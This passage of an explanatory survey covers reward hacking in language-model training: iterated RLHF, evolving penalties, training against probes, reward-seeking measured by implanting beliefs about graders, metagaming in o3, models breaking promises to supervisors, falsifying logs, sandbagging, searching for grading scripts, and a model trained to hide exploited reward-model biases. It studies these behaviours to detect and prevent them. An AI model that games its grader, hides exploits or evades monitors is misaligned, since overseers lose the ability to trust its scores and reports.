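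Redwood's second check is to change only the reasoning in a rollout and see whether the score changes. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the developer has to score each version repeatedly. This test measures how much the reasoning affects the score as well as whether the grader has access to it, and it can detect reasoning that reaches the grader as a summary instead of a direct copy. Random changes could miss a grader that reacts only to rare statements, so developers should also insert the kind of sentence they most want to keep visible, such as an admission of cheating.

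These checks belong both before and during a run, because a developer may not have a representative sample of environments before the first large run, and teams may add environments or edit graders later. The end of training deserves extra attention, since the first Opus 4.6 leak, though small, was concentrated there and could have influenced the finished model.

Redwood estimates that noticing the larger Anthropic leak when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but admits it is speculating wildly about what happened inside the company.

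A written record would address that problem. For each grader, the developer can list the parts of a rollout it may read, name someone responsible for the list, and have the training system reject any input that contains anything else. The developer should also log which version of each grader scored which rollouts, so that if a leak turns up later, the team can work out which models it affected without reconstructing old runs.

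Anthropic's target of less than 0.1% would be a large improvement on 8%, but in a run of ten trillion tokens, graders could still read the reasoning in rollouts totalling up to 10 billion tokens. Developers can reasonably aim for zero where a program can check every input before the grader sees it.

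## Can a reward model be updated faster than the model learns to exploit it?

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the answers the reward model learned from, so developers can retrain it on the policy's current answers. In experiments, this has reduced the later decline in real quality, but policies have kept finding exploits.

### The update loop

The usual name for this method is iterated RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each round has four steps:

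1. Draw pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Have people, or a model standing in for them, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
4. Resume training the policy with the new reward model.

Suppose the first reward model scores long answers too highly, so the policy learns to pad. The next set of comparison pairs contains padded answers, the raters reject the worst of them, and the retrained reward model learns to score padding lower. The first set couldn't have taught it this, because the policy wasn't yet producing padded answers.

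Wolf and colleagues trace the loop to a 2022 Anthropic paper by Yuntao Bai and others. Bai's team found that reward models were unreliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of high-scoring examples. Meta also used several rounds of the loop to train Llama 2 in 2023.

Alternately retraining the reward model and the policy may never reach a stable point, where retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs no longer changes it. A known theorem about repeated retraining guarantees steady progress to such a point, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different reward can make a very different policy optimal. Retraining may therefore replace one exploit with another.

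### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy using 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" model took the place of human raters. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually repeated with eight random seeds.

The experiments compared three design choices:

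| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | Newest comparisons only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all comparisons so far | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; average or minimum score of all the reward models so far; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy for the round | Original model; last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and finishing weights | The original model was most reliable |

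With the best options for data and starting policy, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

In the first round, the policy collapsed and its gold score became negative once it had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at that distance with all three ways of choosing data. Each new reward model was still most accurate near the outputs it had learned from. Its scores drifted from the gold scores again when the policy moved further, though more slowly than in the first round.

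By round four, the reward model trained on all the comparisons had learned from four times as much data as the one trained on only the newest, which probably explains part of its advantage. But fresh data also helped by itself. The policy trained with the newest-only reward model did much better in round four than in round one, even though that reward model had no more comparisons to learn from. This improvement may be larger than it would be in a serious training run, because the first reward model had fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much.

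Reusing old data takes more computing time. Over four rounds, training each reward model on all the data so far means processing ten batches of comparisons (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) instead of four. Combining old reward models did not match training on all the data at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million, using their average or minimum score came close.

### What restarting gains and costs

Restarting each round from the original model discards any exploits the policy has learned. Only the comparisons and the reward model carry over. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite newer reward models. Long optimisation had also made the policy's answers less varied, which left the new reward model with fewer alternatives to reinforce.

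Blending the previous round's starting and final weights partly solved the problem. Scores improved steadily, but after four rounds they were still lower than with restarting, and blending couldn't fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Blending worked better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might eventually match or beat restarting.

Restarting discards most of the policy training. Four rounds of 6,000 steps make 24,000 steps, but the final policy has had only the last 6,000. The first three policies served only to produce answers for the rater, and whatever else they learned is lost, so the final policy can improve only as much as one round allows. This hardly matters for a tiny model, since all four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor. A large laboratory, however, could have to pay for a major training run several times.

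### Writing penalties during the run

A developer can also correct the reward without retraining the reward model or stopping the run. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their version of this Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones and can add one new penalty to a list. For example, one penalty covers replies that ask several questions at once. A smaller model, the judge, then checks every rollout against the list:

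reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The large model can propose a penalty for a habit only after finding it in answers to at least two different prompts, and a second check rejects duplicates. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled rollout triggers it. All this happens in the background during training.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps in each of two tasks. In the first, the model replied to counselling patients and was scored by a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. In the second, it wrote short stories and was scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. Separate benchmarks measured quality, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

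| Task and method | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, counselling quality peaked early in the run and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Dynalize had a lower reward-model score but produced better answers. Its quality also fell after its best checkpoint, but in counselling the drop was about 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 without penalties.

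The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it could have favoured answers that followed its own advice. Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the counselling conversations again, and both still scored Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. However, all three judges were language models and may share biases. The gain was by far the largest on the criterion for natural, unformulaic language, which is close to what many of the penalties enforce. Gains on the other four criteria were 0.19 to 0.35 points.

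Without penalties, the habits were easy to see. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the habits Dynalize had identified, and replies averaged more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. In story writing without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found a similar spillover with monitors that see only outputs. Naming the forum doesn't hide anything, but repetitive reasoning could give a monitor less information.

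### Patches cover only known exploits

Dynalize can't penalise a habit until it appears in several rollouts. Retraining a reward model on past exploits has the same limit, and Baldo and colleagues tested how much this retraining helps. They built about 15,000 new pairs from counselling rollouts, each with one answer that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the reward model's roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained it and ran the training again.

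Quality again rose and then fell while the new reward model's score kept climbing. Baldo and colleagues say the habits in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones, and conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits after each fix. But their two lists of habits overlap quite a lot. Both include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before asking a question, and lecturing about clinical evidence, so the patch apparently failed to remove some of the biases it targeted. Other habits were new, including curt replies such as "Night." Many of the earlier habits had made replies longer, so the curt replies may be an overcorrection.

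This was also a fairly weak patch. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The preferred answer in each new pair had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so any bias the penalties didn't cover could carry over. The new pairs also came from automated verdicts instead of new human comparisons. A full round of iterated RLHF might do better.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives another reason to expect patches to miss some hacks. The researchers trained a probe on outputs from three runs in which the model had learned to hack, then used it to suppress hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data. The probe reduced hacking in both groups, and hacking never became common in the repeats. The paper concludes that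 a probe has to be extremely specific to a run to prevent evasion. Developers rarely want to repeat the run their examples came from, so they should expect less protection than the repeats suggest.

### How far an exploit spreads between updates

Even a perfect fix to a reward model can arrive too late if the model being trained learns the exploit quickly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file that the prompt told the model not to read. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. If we take the final share as 99%, because odds are undefined at 100%, the odds of cheating nearly doubled with each update on average.

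In this invented example, an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts just after the developer updates the reward model. Its odds double at every training step, and each step uses 512 rollouts, as in the Dynalize experiments. The table shows how far the exploit has spread by the next update.

| Steps between updates | Share of rollouts with the exploit at the next update | Rollouts with the exploit already used in training |
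|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | about 16 |
| 10 | 51% | about 400 |
| 20 | 99.9% | about 4,900 |
| 200 | nearly 100% | about 97,000 |

Waiting ten steps instead of five to update the reward model lets the policy learn from about 25 times as many examples of the exploit. After 20 steps, almost all answers use the exploit, so a corrected reward has few honest answers to reinforce. A developer who updates the reward model every 200 steps would probably do better to restart from an earlier policy than to continue.

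The table assumes that the next update fixes the exploit, but somebody has to notice it first. At step 5, when 3% of rollouts contain the exploit, a sample of 32 has only about a one-in-four chance of including two or more examples. A reviewer who needs two examples would probably miss it then and catch it at step 10, when half the rollouts have it. Reading 200 rollouts at step 5 would turn up about six examples, so a larger sample can help as much as a shorter interval.

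Dynalize also reacted more slowly than its five-step schedule suggests. It accepted 20 counselling penalties in 200 steps, about one for every two reviews. Until a penalty explicitly covered replies beginning with "Okay", they spread as quickly as they had without Dynalize. That penalty was probably the one added at step 47, which gives "Okay, so" as an example.

People can't supply thousands of new comparisons every few minutes, so a very short interval requires language models to judge the outputs. Cursor's five-hour loop avoids this by using programmers' own responses, but few products have as many users giving such useful feedback. Developers therefore have to choose between quick corrections from a judge that may itself be wrong and slower corrections from people. Wolf and colleagues used the same interval throughout, so their results can't show which interval best balances speed and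 accuracy.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Updating probes frequently may carry an extra risk. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda worried that retraining a probe every 100 steps, instead of freezing it, could produce a model that no new probe can easily read. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore suggests training against a frozen probe and checking the finished model with a new one.

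A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that retraining the probe is especially risky. The commenter argued that if a model escaped one probe by moving the information to where a new probe can find it, it will probably do the same next time, so each retraining repeats the original risk. A reply countered that repeated retraining creates much more pressure toward a model that no probe can read.

The most direct test so far favours the commenter. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared a frozen probe, a continuously updated one, and one refitted from scratch after every update. The model evaded the frozen probe by shifting its internal activity across the probe's fixed boundary. The other two probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as they followed the changes. Even with refitting after every update, far more often than in Nanda's example, a simple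 linear probe could still detect harmful content.

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire found that how often the developer refits a probe matters less than whether the model's training update passes backwards through the probe or uses only its score. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they trained to avoid harmful answers. The last column is the chance that the original probe, applied to the trained model, ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

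| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Refitted after every update, with the update passing through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Refitted after every update, used only as a score | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Read from a frozen copy of the starting model, used only as a score | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

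Only one of the last two methods updates the signal as the policy changes, but their results were the same. Both made the model refuse more safe requests. When the update passed through the probe, the original probe lost accuracy whether or not the experimenters refitted the probe used in training, and in both cases a newly fitted linear probe recovered most of that accuracy. After 400 updates, the original probe scored 0.30, worse than guessing, while newly fitted probes scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

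Nanda seems to be right that a fresh probe can work after training against a frozen one. These experiments don't show the damage he expected from retraining, but they are too limited to rule it out. Fel and colleagues ran each harmfulness setting with only one seed, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 400 updates is short compared with a large run. Harmfulness may also be a favourable case, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so training favours keeping that information readable, which may not hold for deception.

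The probe tests also used a fixed set of answers, so they couldn't detect a policy that had learned to write new kinds of text that the probe scores incorrectly. A frozen scorer is vulnerable to such text. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer against the frozen copy, the model's answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless.

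## Do models adapt to what they believe about their graders?

Retraining a reward model removes an exploit only after the policy has found it. Policies usually find exploits by trial and error, which requires no knowledge of the grader. But a language model has read a lot about how developers train language models, so it may be able to work out what a grader rewards and act on that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

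The difference matters most when a signal is new. In the earlier example, an exploit started in 0.1% of rollouts, doubled its odds at every step, and reached half of rollouts in about ten steps. If the model had instead learned from a document that the new grader gives the exploit high scores, and tried it in 20% of rollouts from the start, it would reach half in two steps. The model could even start using the exploit before the signal enters the reward, in which case a shadow trial would record high scores from a policy that had never trained on the signal.

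Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader in some way and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model can recall and that changes what it does. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though the two can occur together. For example, a model that marks every difficult unit test to be skipped may do so from habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it expects good behaviour to score highly, which makes reward-seeking hard to detect.

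### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They generated thousands of news articles, memos, style guides and other documents, written as if some claim about a grader were true, and trained the model on them as in pretraining. The documents covered only what the grader preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

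Changing one belief isn't enough to show why a model's behaviour changed. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to for-loops, and then writes more comprehensions. It may be trying to get a high score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early experiment, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

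The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If 80% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second's do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preference instead would have a negative gap. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, and they repeated everything with two more style questions (quotation marks and error handling). They averaged results in log-odds instead of percentages, because a habit that already appears in 98% of programs can rise by only 2 points.

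To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a single gap harder to trust than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

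### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's advantage over all three other parties grew between the first checkpoint and the last, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but inconsistent elsewhere. On coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

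The researchers also tested honesty, because it matters to more people than quotation marks do. In this test, a model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other has learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

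| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. Each percentage comes from roughly 300 attempts by a single altered copy. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

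The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the researchers altered it, so the 87% does not show that the documents made it dishonest. The big change came in the other copy, where believing that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. A developer who tells a model like this that it will be graded on honesty might see better behaviour at once, before any training on the grader's scores. But the improvement might disappear wherever the model expects no such grader.

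The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often. On ten of the task sets, among the longest fifth of reasoning texts, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's advantage still grew on average. This check is weak, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of those ten sets qualified. It's also debatable whether better recall is a rival explanation, because nearly all the recalled preferences were the grader's where the researchers counted, and a model that thinks about its grader more often is arguably more reward-seeking.

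### Models that had already learned to hack

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with a flawed verifier. Both had learned to edit the files containing the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the unmodified originals, using comprehensions against loops and averaging over the three opponents:

| Model | Grader gap, original | Grader gap, reward hacker |
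|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The new documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so learning to cheat one verifier seems to have made the models more responsive to a different grader's preferences about Python code. The effect was smaller in Kimi, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply, though the documents may also have worked less well on a Chinese company's model because they were about OpenAI.

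If this holds more widely, the order in which a developer introduces signals creates a risk that tests of each signal alone don't reveal. A loophole in an early verifier could make the policy more likely to look for what the next grader rewards. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers tested only two models and studied preferences implanted through documents, not a second grader added to a real training run.

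### Reasoning about being graded

OpenAI had already studied the same o3 run by reading the model's chain of thought. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model is metagaming when it suspects it is being tested, or when it obeys a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation. Metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking, since a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

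Over the capabilities training, which contained no alignment tasks, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which the model described its situation as such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in the test with falsified logs, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

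The final version of o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and earlier experiments had shown that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. Such reasoning doesn't always make a model look better behaved. A model may correctly recognise that a dangerous instruction is a test, but wrongly conclude that it will score well by obeying rather than refusing. In a test of power-seeking, reasoning about oversight became much more common during training, while the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started. Developers therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness.

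Alignment training changed metagaming unevenly. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities training with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Attempts with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

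OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model now has better reasons for acting well or has just stopped mentioning the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, raises a similar doubt about alignment training in general. A model that pleases its overseers to serve some later goal might learn more about what graders check without changing its values.

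Stated metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures miss anything the models didn't put into words. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic findings that address this gap. A monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Neither Anthropic finding measures how often a released model would choose the grader's preference over its user's.

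### Biases a model has only read about

A model can also learn about a reward model's flaws from documents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that exploited such flaws and hid the fact, then asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

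1. They trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly like recipes that contain chocolate, and mark down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.
2. They used DPO to make the model prefer answers that exploited more of the biases. This stage covered 46 biases. The researchers held out five others by removing every example in which a classifier found that one of them applied.
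3. They used DPO again to teach the model to hide what it was doing.

The test used five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 questions for each. For example, a request for a traditional hummus recipe gives a model a clear chance to add chocolate, which doesn't belong in the dish. A language model then judged whether each answer exploited the bias. The second stage increased exploitation of both groups, and the third stage left it high. The preference pairs were not supposed to reward exploiting the held-out biases, but the model had read about those biases and had learned from the other 46 that exploiting the biases it had read about was worthwhile.

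How much the model exploited the held-out biases it had read about depended on how it was trained afterward. When the researchers trained it to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, it exploited those biases less than it had just after reading the documents. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias applied but the answer ignored it, so imitation taught the model to ignore it too.

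Sheshadri and colleagues also put news articles describing new biases in the prompt. Some articles attributed a preference to a reward model, and others attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. The difference in how often the model followed the two sets of preferences grew by 11 percentage points over training in a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but hardly grew in the Llama version.

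Asking such a model whether it exploits its graders is no safeguard. Researchers had trained both the original model and its Llama replication to conceal the truth. After this third stage of training, the Llama model almost never confessed to an automated interrogator, even one that knew the biases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a confession rate of 0% in its own baseline audit of that model. Two indirect ways of prompting the original model revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Before the third stage, the Llama model would openly explain that reward models rewarded its odd habits.

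These results show what a model can learn when researchers deliberately teach it. To produce the high-scoring answers for the second stage, Sheshadri and colleagues told the model that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score. Neither they nor the OpenAI and Apollo researchers report a production model that learned an exploit from a description on its own. But such descriptions are being published. For example, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. A developer who uses that reward model next year may be training a policy whose training data already included the paper.

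### Trials that the model can recognise

If the models in a pilot run can tell which grader is in force, or that a test is under way, the comparison between them measures their expectations as well as the effect of training. Medical trials hide from patients who gets the real drug for much the same reason. In this invented example, the developer has added a penalty for misbehaviour and measures how often each model misbehaves:

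| | Prompt resembles a test | Prompt resembles ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty | 20% | 20% |
| Trained with the penalty | 2% | 18% |

A team that ran only the tests in the first column would report a 90% reduction, but the reduction in ordinary use is 10%. This differs from learning to fool a detector because the model does behave well on the test prompts, so even a perfect detector would give it good scores on them.

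Making tests more realistic should help. When Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from deployed products, its average win rate for realism in reward-hacking audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. Perhaps the artificial set-ups hadn't concealed much hacking, or perhaps the models could still recognise the more realistic ones as tests.

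It's also hard to measure how much a model suspects it is being evaluated. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 talked about being evaluated more than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. OpenAI shifted o3's internal activity along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. This improved behaviour on some tests and worsened it on others, and sometimes shifting it either way removed the misbehaviour. A developer should therefore vary several cues, such as the wording, the tools and any mention of scoring, instead of relying on one pair of prompts labelled "test" and "real".

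Training on a new signal may make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness. If a reward based on user approval has the same effect, the trained model would be harder to test than the one it replaces.

Telling a model in the prompt what a new grader prefers is an easy way to test whether it will cater to that grader, but the results are unreliable. Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the user's message to GPT-5.5, a released model with safety training. The model favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. When the researchers added one line that made the task look like a test with a hidden catch, the gaps became −5 and −9. With the two o3 checkpoints, the same approach detected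 reward-seeking in both but did not show the increase seen with the document method.

Developers should at least avoid revealing the grader to the model, by using the same prompts whichever signal is in use and keeping scoring code and rubrics outside the environment where the model works. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints with command-line access searched for grading scripts, rubrics or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts.

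It is hard to keep descriptions of a grader out of the training data. Before a trial begins, a team can search its data for distinctive phrases from the rubric and for reports of the grader's known flaws. But it can't withdraw a published paper, and a model with web access may find one during a task. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from guessing that a coding grader runs unit tests. If old documents in the training data still describe a retired signal as current, a model might keep trying to satisfy it.

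A more direct check would apply the document method to a new grader before adding it to the reward. The developer could teach two disposable copies of the current policy opposite claims about the grader's preferences, then measure how far their behaviour diverges. A large difference would warn that the policy may respond to what it is told about the grader as well as to the grader's scores. A small difference would be less informative. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents and training settings to work, and they warn that finding no effect on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it never adopted the implanted belief.

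## How do developers notice gaming during a run, and what do they do then?

No trial can guarantee that a policy won't game a signal during training, so developers also check for gaming during the run. Most of the signs are simple statistics that they can compute from stored rollouts. These statistics can't show what the policy is doing, so someone has to read the rollouts behind them before deciding how to respond.

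### When two scores move apart

The best-known sign of gaming is a trained score that keeps rising while a held-out score falls, as happened in Yang and colleagues' rubric experiment. To check for this, developers have the current policy answer a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and score the answers with both signals.

A fall in the held-out pass rate has to be larger than the noise. Suppose the held-out signal passes 30% of the answers to 400 prompts. The standard error is 2.3 points for that pass rate and 3.2 points for the difference between two checkpoints tested on different prompts, so a real fall of 3 points would be easy to miss. Using the same 400 prompts each time helps, because most results will be the same at both checkpoints. If the result changes on only 10% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.6 points.

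An average can also rise while gaming spreads. Suppose true quality starts at 60 on every kind of task. The policy learns a cheat that works on 5% of tasks, and quality there falls to 20, while ordinary learning raises quality on the rest to 63. The overall average still rises to 60.9. Comparing the two scores separately for each training environment would expose the cheat, though each comparison would use fewer prompts and be noisier.

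A held-out score also misses any gaming that doesn't change what it measures. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model learned to replace the function that checked its code, and the held-out score came from the full set of real unit tests. After training without safeguards, 79% of the model's answers failed those tests and passed only its own replacement. Another 14% replaced the function but also passed the real tests, so a correctness score counts them as successes. The researchers found these cases because they also recorded whether each answer defined a test function.

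### Scores that follow length or style

A developer can check whether the score tracks a superficial feature, such as response length, by correlating the two within each group of rollouts for the same prompt. Correlating them across different prompts would be misleading because some questions need longer answers.

Suppose four answers to one prompt are 200, 300, 400 and 500 words long and score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation between length and score is 0.99, and the score rises by 0.14 for every extra 100 words. If the average answer has grown by 200 words since the run began and the average score has risen by 0.3, length could account for 0.28 of that rise. But the longer answers may score higher because they are better. The developer can find out more by padding some answers with empty sentences and scoring them again. If the padded versions score higher, the signal is rewarding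 length itself.

Longer answers can also mean that the policy is getting past a detector. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, the model's answers became much longer than in other runs, and the language model judge was less accurate on long answers, so it missed more hacks. The judge was right on 67% of hacks in a fixed test set but only about 50% during training. In a run with a probe, later answers had more superfluous code comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The researchers call this second pattern more speculative because they relied on Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the differences.

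Correlations only cover features that someone thought to measure. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to find the features automatically by working backwards from how training changed the model. They first train a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the others come from the starting model. The network's scores approximate whatever training rewarded. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, then splits each score into contributions from those features. The last step compares each feature's contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution:

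hacking index = (average on hacked examples − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

If a feature normally adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 on hacked examples, its index is 3. Beigi and colleagues flag features with an index above 2 that also raise the score on the hacked examples.

They tested the method on a synthetic overoptimisation task, on padded answers and on needless refusals. Given one hacked answer and one clean answer, it ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for treating high reward as suspicious. But the method needs examples of the hack, so it is better at explaining a hack already found than at discovering a new one. The reward it reconstructs also isn't unique, because different rewards can produce the same policy.

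### Answers unlike the starting model's

If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, as Gao and colleagues suspected, a developer can measure how unfamiliar the answers have become. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and is trained to keep only the information that helps predict which answer people prefer.

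Miao and colleagues compress many answers from the starting model, then calculate the mean μ of the resulting lists and their covariance Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new answer with list h, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D² measures how far an answer lies from the mean, relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the list has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 2 on the first number has a D² of 4. One that differs by only 0.5 on the second has a D² of 25, so it is more unusual, even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

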